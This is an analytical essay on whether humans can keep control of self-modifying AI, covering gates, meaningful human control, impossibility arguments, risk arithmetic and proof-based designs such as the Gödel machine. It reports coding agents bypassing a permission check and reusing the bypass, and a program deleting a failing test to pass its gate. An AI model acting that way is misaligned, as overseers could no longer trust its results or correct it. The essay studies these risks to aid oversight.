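# Can humans keep control of software that rewrites itself?

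## Programs that change their own code, and what it means to control them

A self-modifying system is a program that can change its own code, settings or learned parameters and then run the changed version. People normally write and install changes to software, but a self-modifying system writes at least some of the changes itself, and in some designs it also helps decide which to keep. If it can also change the process that produces later changes, so that one round of improvement can make the next more productive, researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

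Self-rewriting software was mostly theory for decades, but parts of it are now engineering. The literature has grown quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) collects 1,250 papers from 2024 onwards, 74% of them from 2026. People disagree about whether anyone can keep control of such programs, partly because "control" can mean anything from having a power switch to approving every line of code.

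### The loop

In the basic process, the program proposes a change to itself, and a gate accepts or rejects it. The gate may be a test, a proof check or a human reviewer. If the gate accepts the change, the new version replaces the old one, and the next round starts from the new version.

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, describe a round of self-modification in symbols. Sₜ is the system's state after t rounds, including the underlying machine, the stored memory and tools, and the learned parameters. An updater Uₜ turns past experience into a set of candidate changes, and an evaluator Jₜ, which is the gate, guides the choice of one candidate, Δ. The new state is then Sₜ₊₁ = F(Sₜ, Δ), where F applies the change. Gong and colleagues point out that the formula doesn't guarantee that the new state is better or safer than the old one. U and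 J also have the subscript t because in some systems the updater and the gate change from round to round.

A limited version of this loop is already routine. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a test in which Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run faster while it still passes the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. In May 2025 the average speedup was about threefold. By April 2026 a newer Claude model was reaching about 52-fold, on a task where a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. People set the goal and the checks beforehand, and Claude does not modify its own code.

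The loop can go wrong even when every part works as built. Suppose a payments program has a slow routine that sorts a list of amounts in ascending order, and the program is allowed to rewrite it. The gate runs 200 test lists and accepts any new version that sorts them all correctly in less time. The program proposes a routine that stores the amounts in a structure that holds each value only once, then reads the values out in order. Given 3, 1, 2 it correctly returns 1, 2, 3, but given 3, 1, 3 it returns 1, 3 and loses the second 3. None of the 200 lists contains a repeated number, so the new routine passes every test, runs faster and goes into service, where it counts two customers as one if they pay the same amount on the same day.

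The next round can make this worse. Suppose the gate tests later proposals by comparing their output on real lists with that of the faulty version now in service. It will reject a correct routine, one that keeps both 3s, because the outputs differ.

### What "correct" refers to

When people call a program correct, they may be thinking of any of four things. The intent is what the people responsible want, whether or not they have written it down, such as a list of every payment, smallest first. The specification is the written statement of what the program must do. The code is the text that the machine executes. The behaviour is what happens when that code runs on a particular machine with particular inputs. The behaviour can be wrong even when the code looks right, for instance if a list of a billion payments exhausts the memory.

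Verification means showing that a program meets its specification, and validation means showing that the specification captures the intent. The missing payment could come from a failure of either, and each would need a different remedy.

Suppose the specification requires the output to contain exactly the same items as the input, including any duplicates, in ascending order. Then the specification is fine, but the new routine violates it. The tests missed the violation because 200 lists are a small sample of all possible lists. This is a verification failure, and a better test set or a mathematical proof would expose the violation.

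Suppose the specification requires only that every amount in the input appear in the output, in ascending order. Many people would approve it without a second look, but the output 1, 3 satisfies it despite the missing payment. A flawless proof that the routine meets this specification would not reveal the error. Someone has to check whether the specification matches what the accounts department needs, because nothing in the propose-check-replace loop does. The gate checks a proposal against the specification or, more often, against a proxy score, a measurable quantity such as tests passed that stands in for what people want.

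Research on self-improvement mostly takes the goal as given. Chen and colleagues classify systems by what they improve and by who validates the improvement, and they acknowledge that this classification does not cover whether the criterion in use is still the right one.

### What the program can edit

The payments program could rewrite only one small routine. A system built around a language model has several editable layers, which differ in how easily people can inspect a change and how much damage a bad one can do.

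Learned parameters are numbers set during training, and a large model has billions of them. Changing them can alter behaviour across many tasks at once, and a reviewer cannot tell what a change will do by reading the numbers, as she could with a changed line of code.

The scaffold, often called the harness in the literature, is the ordinary code around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. People can open and inspect this code. The system can also edit it, and Chen and colleagues consider such edits the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. These changes also last. Gong and colleagues compare two coding agents, which are language models that write and run code over many steps. Both find a fix that works by bypassing a permission check. One agent retains nothing, so the harm ends there. The other stores the fix as a reusable skill and gets a high task score for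 it. It then uses the skill in later tasks without the circumstances that produced it, and a model trained on those tasks may absorb the same shortcut into its parameters.

The improvement procedure determines which changes the system proposes, what experience it bases them on, and how often it makes them. The gate determines which of these changes are adopted. The guardrails are the permissions, isolated test environments and logs that limit or record what the program does while it runs.

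For control, the improvement procedure and the gate (with its guardrails) matter most. A bad change to the parameters or the scaffold still has to pass the gate, and a later check may catch it if it slips through, but a bad change to the gate alters the standard used in every later check. Suppose the payments program can edit its own test file. Someone adds a test with a repeated amount, and the current routine fails it. The program can then get a passing result by either repairing the routine or deleting the test. A gate based only on the share of tests passed rates both edits equally, and deletion is easier. Changes to the improvement procedure are less obvious, but a procedure that starts producing a thousand proposals a day instead of ten can overwhelm the human reviewers even if every individual check stays the same.

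Chen and colleagues mainly distinguish bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, which changes both the system and the criteria of improvement without a fixed external standard. Nearly all of the papers they collected study the bounded kind, usually with an automatic signal and a person who audits the results. Systems that rewrite their own definition of "better" with no human review are rare in the published work, though they add that outsiders see only what the leading companies choose to publish. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, the law and computer science professor Jonathan Zittrain observes that people may give each new AI the job of refining the definition of "better". Descendants a few generations on could then be quite unlike their ancestors. He also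 takes the fact that AIs may be given this job as a sign of how hard it is to start such a process.

A fixed gate can still be a bad one. Gong and colleagues distinguish evaluator drift, in which the criteria themselves change, from the distortion that a fixed but biased evaluator produces. That distortion alone was enough to make the payment vanish.

### Meaningful control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where governments and campaigners agreed that humans should keep such control but had no detailed account of what it was. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed an account with two conditions, adapted from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza.

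The first condition is tracking, which requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the humans behind it and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. If those reasons or facts had been different, its behaviour would have changed to match. A good record does not prove that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. They also require the responsiveness to hold "demonstrably and verifiably", so a system that happens to do what people want does not qualify until someone can show that it will continue to do so.

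The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and that same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The paper describes programmers who know a weapon's limits but think commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. The condition fails in this case because no one person has both kinds of understanding.

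The paper's worked cases are weapons and self-driving cars. A self-modifying system has to meet the conditions again after each accepted change, because the change may have replaced the mechanism that tracked people's reasons, and the engineer who understood version 1 may have only a vague idea of how version 40 works. Meaningful control over such a system therefore means that people can understand, direct, stop and correct it well enough that its behaviour follows their intent, both before and after it changes.

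This requires much less than total control. Nobody has to approve every action or even be nearby. Pilots by default defer to collision-avoidance systems in split-second emergencies, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think the aircraft is still under human control if people have done their checks beforehand and the designers made those checks possible. They also do not require tracking to be perfect, and allow for a reasonable threshold of reliability that depends on the purpose.

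Control also requires more than an off switch. A person can be "in the loop", able to intervene, but lack the information or the options to do anything useful. The paper's example is an operator whose whole task is to push a button when a light goes on. The payments program always had an off switch, but its owners had no reason to use it because they had no sign that payments were disappearing. Using it would also not have restored the lost entries.

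On this account, both conditions are necessary for meaningful control, but they may not be sufficient. Meaningful control also does not guarantee good outcomes. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful control and is to blame for what it does. People can also disagree about whose reasons a system ought to track, and engineering cannot settle that moral dispute.

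### How far this has gone in 2026

Some research agents, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, edit their own scaffolds. Companies also use AI to help build AI, in a wider loop that includes people. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code merged into its codebase, but says of AI that fully builds its own successor, "We are not there yet". In September, the company added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that "leads" means the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

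These figures come from the company, and its own model helped produce them. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July records, had Claude study how they were done, and had a separate Claude grader assign the automation levels. Some outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, which studied the company from August to October and estimated that its models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR found researchers using the models mainly as assistants rather than replacements, and that Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

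A Claude model that writes code for its successor is not, strictly speaking, editing itself, and people still choose the research directions. But code review is changing too. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to the codebase before they merge.

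## The view that control has been assumed and never shown

People were arguing about whether a machine could escape its makers' orders long before any program could rewrite itself. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote of the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." On the usual reading, a machine that only carries out orders stays under the control of whoever gives them.

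In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) answered Lovelace in two ways. He first took her to mean that a machine can never surprise anyone. *What got lost in translation when Alan Turing translated Ada Lovelace* calls this reading peculiar, and it is, because the total of a long column of figures can surprise the person using an adding machine even though the machine has originated nothing. His second answer was that a machine might learn. He compared an ordinary machine to an atomic pile below critical size. A neutron that enters the pile causes a disturbance that dies away, much as an idea put into a machine produces one response and then nothing. In a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing asked whether a machine could respond to an idea like this, and recursive self-improvement would be one way to do so.

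Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that people could lose control of programs that modify themselves. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, had in mind the checkers programs of the day. From time to time these programs stopped playing, reviewed the record of past games, and changed the weights they gave to things like captured pieces and mobility to better fit the won games. After 10 to 20 hours of this, they could beat the person who had programmed them. They could modify only their own weights, but Wiener thought they had already escaped their makers' completely effective control.

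Wiener worried mostly about time. He allowed that people may, in principle, come to understand any machine they build, but perhaps only long after it has finished its task. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he can't feel where his limbs are. The owner of a bottle factory set to maximize productivity can stop it whenever he likes, but he may go bankrupt with unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. If people can't intervene in time, Wiener concluded, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

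Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* four months later. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces a passage in which he insisted that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have come from the programmer, either directly or through rules the programmer specified. Samuel (1981), commenting on one of Wiener's earlier papers, wrote that Wiener's fears had turned out "largely unjustified".

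Samuel was right about where a machine's behaviour comes from, but this doesn't answer Wiener's point. In the payments program, every step follows from rules that people wrote: propose a faster routine, run 200 tests, keep the routine if it passes. Nobody told the program to lose payments, but it does. A person can give an order without knowing what it will lead to, and control requires some of that knowledge. People can therefore lose control through their own failings, as Samuel half conceded in 1981 when he endorsed a line from Wiener's calmer period, that the dangers of machines are those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings".

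### The charge against safety research

Wiener left open whether people could learn to keep up. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that they can't, at least not fully. He objects that computer scientists normally check that a problem isn't unsolvable before they invest in solving it, yet AI safety researchers publish hundreds of papers a year that all assume people can control very capable machines. He could find no proof that such control is possible even in principle.

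Yampolskiy found that optimists offered opinions rather than rigorous arguments. One writer, Baumann, estimated a 90% chance of solving a narrow version of the problem, then lowered it to 80% after considering what other thoughtful people believed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called a good enough solution "feasible but not easy". To his credit, Yampolskiy also examined the pessimists and reported the same lack of rigour.

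He defines the control problem as how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. He focuses on the hardest case, a recursively self-improving superintelligence, which is far more capable than people and keeps improving the process by which it improves. Fields like cryptography also plan for the worst case, because a defence that works there will work in every easier case. He also thinks that technology will eventually force people to face such a system, and that they will get only one attempt at controlling it.

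A method for controlling a self-improving superintelligence would presumably also control a payments program, but a proof that nobody can control the superintelligence would not show that the payments program is uncontrollable. Yampolskiy says that a program that plays tic-tac-toe is "in every sense fully controllable", and he leaves the easy and average cases to future work. Most self-modifying systems that exist in 2026 fall between tic-tac-toe and superintelligence, in the range he does not examine. They are agents that edit their own scaffolds, usually while a fixed evaluator scores the results.

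### Four ways to stop a car

Yampolskiy's paper centres on four types of control, which he illustrates with a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!"

Under explicit control, the car stops immediately when told to, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder. Under aligned control, the software infers that the passenger probably wants a restroom and drives to the first rest stop. Under delegated control, the passenger doesn't need to speak, and the car stops at a gym because the software's model of her predicts that a workout would do her good.

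Yampolskiy argues that none of the four types of control gives people both safety and control with 100% certainty. He says explicit control fails because of a paradox, delegated control is not control, and the two types in between trade safety against control without guaranteeing either. He writes that humanity can be protected or respected, but not both.

In the paradox, a person gives an explicitly controlled AI the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also violated the order, so either way it isn't under explicit control. Yampolskiy models this on the sentence "This sentence is false" and on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, whose proof builds a mathematical statement that refers to its own unprovability.

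This does establish that no system can fulfil every order that a person can phrase. But the result doesn't depend on the system being intelligent or modifying itself. A private can't obey the order "Disobey!", yet armies still have a fair amount of control over their soldiers. Yampolskiy says that his order differs from an impossible one like "draw a four-sided triangle", because following his order is what breaks it. That logical difference is real, but it doesn't matter for control, because in both cases the fault lies with an order that no behaviour would satisfy.

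Engineers can also easily avoid the paradox of an order to disobey. The tic-tac-toe program accepts only a handful of moves as input, and none of them means "disobey". A system with a richer vocabulary can flag the contradiction and request clarification. Orders about other orders are harmless as long as they refer to something definite, like "Disregard what I told you on Tuesday". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that meaningful control means that a system responds to people's reasons. If they are right, a system that flags a nonsensical order does better than one that tries to execute it.

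Yampolskiy's case against delegated control targets a particular proposal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI safety, once suggested that an AI should carry out what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up closer together. Yampolskiy objects that this idealised humanity might have values that people today would find unacceptable, perhaps even antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to bring new people into existence. An AI that served those values would then be in conflict with everyone now alive. This is a good objection to handing everything over to an extrapolation that nobody can check, but it doesn't prove that every delegation is unsafe. The claim that delegated control gives people no control is true by definition, since Yampolskiy describes it as the case in which the AI is in charge.

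That leaves implicit and aligned control, the kinds people would want in a car. For these, Yampolskiy presents a pair of curves, with autonomy rising and control falling as capability grows, and states that more autonomy means less safety. He doesn't derive the curves from anything, and sometimes they look wrong. A collision-avoidance system that pilots defer to in a split-second emergency has more autonomy than one that only sounds a warning, and it makes the passengers safer.

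A summary of the paper by von Wendt and Ellen on the forum LessWrong drew much the same objection. One commenter agreed that controlling a superintelligence is a severe problem, but complained that the argument treats two extreme points of a large space poorly and dismisses everything between them. Another reader, Linda Linsefors, thought the summary led with some of the paper's weakest parts and undersold the most important one, its survey of impossibility results from other fields.

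### Borrowed impossibilities

The survey uses the standard argument that if solving problem A would require solving problem B, and B is unsolvable, then A is unsolvable too. Yampolskiy collects candidates for B from control theory, philosophy, economics, computer science and other fields. The computer science results, which include Rice's theorem about what no program can decide about all other programs, need a separate discussion. The control theory examples show how much the argument depends on whether solving A really requires solving B.

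One of Yampolskiy's arguments uses Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem, which holds that any regulator that is both maximally successful and maximally simple must have the same structure as the system it regulates, and so be a model of it. Yampolskiy argues that people can't regulate a superintelligence because they can't model one. But the theorem describes the best possible regulator, and a cruder one might still achieve something.

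Ashby's law of requisite variety is a more serious challenge to human control. Suppose a system can face ten different disturbances, the regulator has three possible responses, and any single response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. Each response can then produce a given outcome for only one disturbance, so at most three disturbances can end in the same outcome. Ten disturbances will therefore produce at least four different outcomes, whatever the regulator chooses. If only one outcome is acceptable, the regulator can't guarantee it. A person with a few buttons, facing a machine that can do millions of things, seems to be in the same position. But the argument assumes that one response never produces the same outcome for two disturbances, and cutting the power, if it works, does this for many different situations. Whether it would work on a system that could anticipate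 it is a separate, harder question.

Ashby also showed that a regulator that acts only on errors can never be perfect. A thermostat detects that a room is cooling only after the room has cooled a little, so if it kept the temperature exactly constant, it would lose the information it needs. It can still keep a house within a degree or so of the target temperature. In a passage that Yampolskiy himself quotes, Ashby compares his law to the conservation of energy, which at first seemed only an obstacle but later proved very valuable to engineers.

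These results rule out perfect control under their assumptions. The conclusion about AI follows only if adequate control of a self-improving system requires what the theorem rules out, and the examples from control theory don't show that it does.

### Perpetual motion and perpetual safety

In 2024 Yampolskiy compared the problem of repeated change to perpetual motion. Physicists know that nobody can build a machine that runs forever without a supply of energy, yet, he said, computer scientists want a "perpetual safety device" that guarantees each new version is as safe as the last while the system rewrites its code indefinitely.

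The comparison with perpetual motion shows how much people would be asking for. Conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion, but nobody has shown that a similar law rules out safety. A perpetual motion machine also, by definition, gets no energy from outside, whereas a self-modifying system can get outside help at every step from people, tests and proofs.

Remmelt Ellen, who co-wrote the LessWrong summary, and his mentor Forrest Landry have tried to supply the missing mechanism. They consider machinery that learns and that maintains and manufactures all its own parts, with no people working in the mines, chemical plants or chip factories. They argue that such machinery could control itself only through a feedback loop that detects what is happening, models it, simulates what will follow, compares the result with reference values and corrects course. Every step is incomplete, because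 the sensors detect only a tiny share of the machinery's effects on the world and the models cover even less.

Ellen and Landry then argue from evolution. Some parts will have uncorrected effects that happen to help those parts persist and multiply, so they become more common. A correction system removes only the harmful variants it can detect, which leaves the undetectable ones to spread. Over time the whole assembly drifts towards making the world suit its own hardware, which needs different conditions from human bodies. Melting silicon for chips, for instance, takes temperatures above 1,400 °C. Ellen and Landry conclude that people would die out. Landry estimates that this kind of selection would take less than 500 years to cause extinction across the ecosystem.

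Unlike the "Disobey!" paradox, this argument is about change, and it applies even if the machinery isn't hostile. But it has gaps. Ellen frames the question as whether the control that is possible exceeds the control that is necessary. He argues at length that people can't have total control, but that doesn't show they can't have enough, and nobody has measured how much is enough. Selection also needs variation that survives copying, and digital copying with error checks suppresses much of it. Ellen would answer that learning keeps creating new variants, however faithful the copying. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show which process has the greater effect.

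One critic argued that a sufficiently capable and well-aligned AI would notice the drift and steer away from it. Ellen replied that there are more interactions than finite hardware could measure or model. Neither gave a calculation. Ellen left the formal reasoning out of his account to keep it brief, so the argument remains a hypothesis about a kind of machinery that doesn't exist yet.

### Who has to prove what

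Von Wendt and Ellen present two claims. The first is that anyone who says the control problem is solvable has the burden of proving it, ideally by producing a working method. The second is that people will never find a safe design for superintelligence because "no such design is possible". The second claim also needs proof, and it is much stronger than the claim that some design might work.

Years before Yampolskiy's paper, Yudkowsky argued that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design of a mind, including those nobody has thought of. Yampolskiy quotes him at length. One counterexample would refute such a claim. People who called heavier-than-air flight impossible made the same kind of claim. Yudkowsky also notes that "impossible" can mean either that something has been mathematically ruled out from stated axioms or that "I can't see any way to do that", and says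 he has always used the word in the second sense. He was not optimistic, and thought it more likely that the problem was solvable but that no one would get around to solving it in time.

Paul Christiano, another safety researcher whom Yampolskiy quotes, adds that early failure to solve the problem is weak evidence that it can't be solved. He says clean algorithmic problems usually turn out to be either solvable within ten years or provably impossible, so a few years without a solution mean little unless they produce an impossibility proof. If the clean versions of the problem do prove impossible, he expects a messier version that tends to break down into a long list of relatively easy tasks. His rule of thumb has exceptions, such as the P versus NP question, which asks whether every puzzle with quickly checkable answers is also quickly solvable and has been open since 1971. His argument also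 gets weaker with each year of work that yields no solution. Christiano adds that an impossibility proof would be useful because it would help people agree not to build such a system.

Neither Yampolskiy nor his opponents have met their burden of proof on the theoretical question. In practice, though, anyone who proposes to run a particular self-modifying system that could affect other people is claiming that it will stay under control. The lack of proof that it won't is poor support for that claim. Regulators don't license a drug just because nobody has proved it unsafe. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly require a system's responsiveness to be demonstrable. Yampolskiy's objection to assuming control therefore applies to such proposals even if all his impossibility arguments fail.

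### Whether certainty is the right standard

Yampolskiy's standard is 100% safety. He accepts that people can make AI safer, but he doesn't think that is enough when human existence is at stake, because then "there is no such thing as partial safety". He doesn't hold to this consistently. In *The Uncontrollability of AI*, his short version of the paper in Daily Philosophy, he writes that no version of human control over AI is achievable and, a few paragraphs later, that an equilibrium between control and autonomy is humanity's best chance. In the full paper, he allows that a system at such an equilibrium could be very beneficial and present only a limited risk. If so, partial safety is possible, and the size of the risk matters.

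No physical machine meets the 100% standard, because a stray particle can flip a bit in the memory that holds even a program proven correct. A standard that nothing meets also can't help anyone choose between a careful design and a reckless one. Yampolskiy fairly replies that people learn from most accidents and try again, which they couldn't do after an extinction. That is a reason to demand a very small chance of failure, but not a reason to demand zero.

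Yudkowsky proposed a more usable standard when he described what an impossibility proof would have to show. One such proof would show that an AI can't modify itself over many rounds with knowable stability and "bounded low cumulative failure probability". "Cumulative" means that the limit applies to the whole series of changes, and "knowable" means that people can establish the stability beforehand.

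### The arithmetic of repeated change

Suppose each change has the same independent chance *p* of going irreparably wrong. The chance that *n* changes all go right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.1%, that chance is about 1% after 10 changes, 9.5% after 100 and 63% after 1,000. A system that adopts ten changes a day reaches 1,000 in a little over three months. To keep the chance of any failure to 1% over 1,000 changes, *p* would have to be about one in 100,000.

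Now suppose the first change carries the same 0.1% risk and each later change carries half the risk of the one before. The sum of these risks, 0.1% + 0.05% + 0.025% and so on, never exceeds 0.2%. The chance that at least one change goes wrong can't be greater than this sum, so it stays at or below 0.2% for any number of changes, whether or not the failures are independent.

Halving isn't the only pattern that works. The table gives the chance of at least one failure for four patterns, with independent failures.

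| Chance that change number *n* fails | After 10 changes | After 1,000 changes | With no end to the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every time | 1.0% | 63% | approaches 100% |
| 0.1% divided by *n* | 0.29% | 0.75% | approaches 100%, but passes 50% only after about 10³⁰⁰ changes |
| 0.1% divided by *n*² | 0.15% | 0.16% | stays below 0.17% |
| 0.1%, then half as much each time | 0.20% | 0.20% | stays at or below 0.2% |

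The second row matters for arguments like Ellen's, that a machine which keeps changing will eventually reach an unsafe state. This can be true but have no practical importance, because no machine will ever make 10³⁰⁰ changes. But if the risk is constant, the machine would become unsafe within months.

The 63% figure also holds only if changes fail independently. Suppose instead there is a 0.1% chance that the gate has a blind spot that ruins every change, and otherwise nothing goes wrong. Each change has a 0.1% chance of failing, but the chance of at least one failure in a thousand changes is still only 0.1%.

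For the risk to fall fast enough, each change has to be safer than the last. A gate that runs the same 200 tests on similar proposals gives no reason to expect that, and if the proposals get more complicated as the system improves, the risk may well rise. The gate could improve too, but it would have to improve faster than the proposals become harder to check, and each improvement to the gate is another change that can go wrong. The risk could also fall if the changes became smaller as the system matured. Alternatively, people could stop the system from making more changes after the first ten.

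Someone would then have to know that the risk was falling, and testing can't establish this for long. As a rough statistical rule, *N* trials without a failure support a failure chance of at most about 3/*N*, with 95% confidence. Supporting a failure chance of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials. In the halving pattern, the tenth change has a failure chance of about one in 512,000, which would take about 1.5 million clean trials to support, and the twentieth would take about 1.6 billion. Only an argument about how the system works could justify failure chances this low. A single proof covering every later change would be enough, because almost all of the risk would then lie in the proof's assumptions and would not grow with the number of changes.

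## The view that each change can be proved safe before it is made

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a machine that changes its own code only after it has proved that the change is worth making. The proof must also cover all the later changes that change leads to, so risk would not build up with each one as it does with testing. Nobody has built a full working version, but the design shows clearly what control by proof would involve.

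### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a computer with a single lifetime of T steps. At each step it may receive a reward, a number that arrives with its other inputs. At time t its goal is to maximize a utility function, typically the expected sum of all the rewards still to come:

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

The expectation E reflects what the designers know about the machine's surroundings. They can replace the goal with any other that they can write as a formula.

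The initial software has two parts. One deals with the outside world and can be any existing learning program, even a mediocre one. The other searches for proofs. The designers also supply axioms, the statements from which proofs may start. These cover what each hardware instruction does to the memory, what resources actions use, which inputs count as rewards, how the surroundings may respond, the rules of arithmetic and probability, the text of the initial software, and the utility function. The software can contain a full description of itself without circularity, because a program can print its own text.

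The proof searcher runs many small programs that construct proofs. They can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording something observed in the memory, so no invalid step can get in. Such a program can also write a candidate rewrite, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*. The machine adopts the rewrite if the proof ends in a statement of this form, for a stated time:

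u(run *switchprog*) > u(keep searching)

It checks that the stated time hasn't passed, waits for it, and then transfers control to *switchprog*, which may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

Finding such a proof could take a very long time. The searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of the running time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. Suppose the programming language has ten instructions, and the shortest program that produces a useful proof is 20 instructions long and runs for a millionth of a second. Its share is one part in 10²⁰, so the search takes about three million years. Schmidhuber proves that his method is as fast as any other up to a constant factor, but in this example the constant is 10²⁰. An early rewrite could speed up the searcher, but the machine has to use the original searcher to find that rewrite.

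### What the optimality theorem promises

Schmidhuber's main theorem states that, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", by which he means that making it now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one. The proof is short. The alternative to switching is to keep searching, and the value of searching already includes every rewrite the search would later find. If a better rewrite were worth waiting for, the machine could not have proved that switching now was better.

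He uses the same reasoning to answer people who ask what prevents later changes from being destructive. Utility covers everything up to the end of the machine's life, so a proof that the first rewrite raises utility must account for all the rewrites it leads to.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. Researchers call a gate sound if it never accepts a bad change, and complete if it never rejects a good one. The Gödel machine is meant to be sound but not complete, since it ignores every improvement it can't prove. Schmidhuber thinks this shouldn't worry anyone, because if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, humans can't do much either. But people often adopt improvements that they have tested but not proved, and many turn out well. *Darwin Gödel Machine* calls it impossible in practice to prove most changes beneficial, and replaces the proofs with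 coding tests. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which Schmidhuber co-wrote with Wang, Piękos and others, also uses agents that edit their own code, to approximate the ideal Gödel machine.

Consistency is also not enough, because consistent axioms can be false. Suppose the payments program were a Gödel machine, and its axioms included the statement that no two customers ever pay the same amount on the same day. The other axioms don't contradict this. The machine could then prove that the faulty routine, which drops repeated amounts, is faster and never loses a payment. It would install the routine, and the change would be optimal according to the theorem. The theorem is guaranteed to hold for real payments only if the axioms are true.

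The utility function may be wrong too. A Gödel machine can change its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better by the standard of the old one, so a mistake in the original goal will tend to stay. Schmidhuber mentions tasks in which the machine gets the most reward by repeating, as fast as possible, one action that activates a pleasure centre. In that case it may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. He calls such environments uninteresting, but they would probably matter to someone who had built the machine to do something else.

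### Approving a successor that nobody can predict

Schmidhuber's theorem applies once the machine has found a proof. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff gave a reason to doubt that a machine could find proofs for many of the rewrites it would otherwise make. They studied "tiling" agents, which build successors similar to themselves, which then do the same, much as identical tiles cover a floor.

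Proving a change safe is difficult because the improved successor is supposed to be smarter than the agent that makes the change. If an agent could predict its successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart as the successor. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the mathematics of AI safety, call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. They call reliable reasoning about smarter successors Vingean reflection. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces their paper on the subject.

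It is sometimes possible to reason about a program's behavior without predicting its exact actions. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't predict its moves, because if they could, they would have played as well as it did. *Vingean reflection*, an article on the Alignment Forum, points out that they did know how it searched through possible games, which gave them good reason to believe it was trying to win. A self-modifying agent has to approve its successor on similarly general grounds, such as "whatever action it takes, that action will be safe".

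One natural ground is that the successor will act only on proofs. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent of this kind. It has a fallback action f, such as doing nothing, and a clever but untrusted component that suggests something better. Each suggested action a must come with a proof, in some formal theory T, that

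EU(a) ≥ EU(f)

where EU is expected utility. If the proof checks out, the agent does a, and otherwise it does f. Anyone who believes that T proves only true statements can see that this agent never does worse than its fallback, however bad the suggestions are.

Suppose the agent considers replacing itself with a successor built the same way. It could try to reuse the argument for its own design: the successor will either take its fallback action or do something that T proves is at least as good, so it will be fine. To use this argument, the agent has to establish that whatever T proves about these actions is true. Its designers believe that, but the agent reasons entirely within T, and T can't prove it.

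### Löb's theorem

Let T be a consistent formal theory that includes basic arithmetic, and write □A for the arithmetical statement that T proves A. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed the following:

If T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

In words, T can establish that a proof of A would be trustworthy only if it can already prove A. The derivation uses three facts about provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb Conditions:

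- If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- T proves □A → □□A.

It also uses a sentence L that refers to its own provability, like the one Gödel constructed, for which T proves L ↔ (□L → A). Suppose T also proves □A → A.

1. T proves L → (□L → A), so by the first two conditions it proves □L → (□□L → □A).
2. By the third condition T proves □L → □□L, so it proves □L → □A.
3. By the supposition T proves □A → A, so it proves □L → A.
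4. But □L → A is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and by the first condition it proves □L.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give A.

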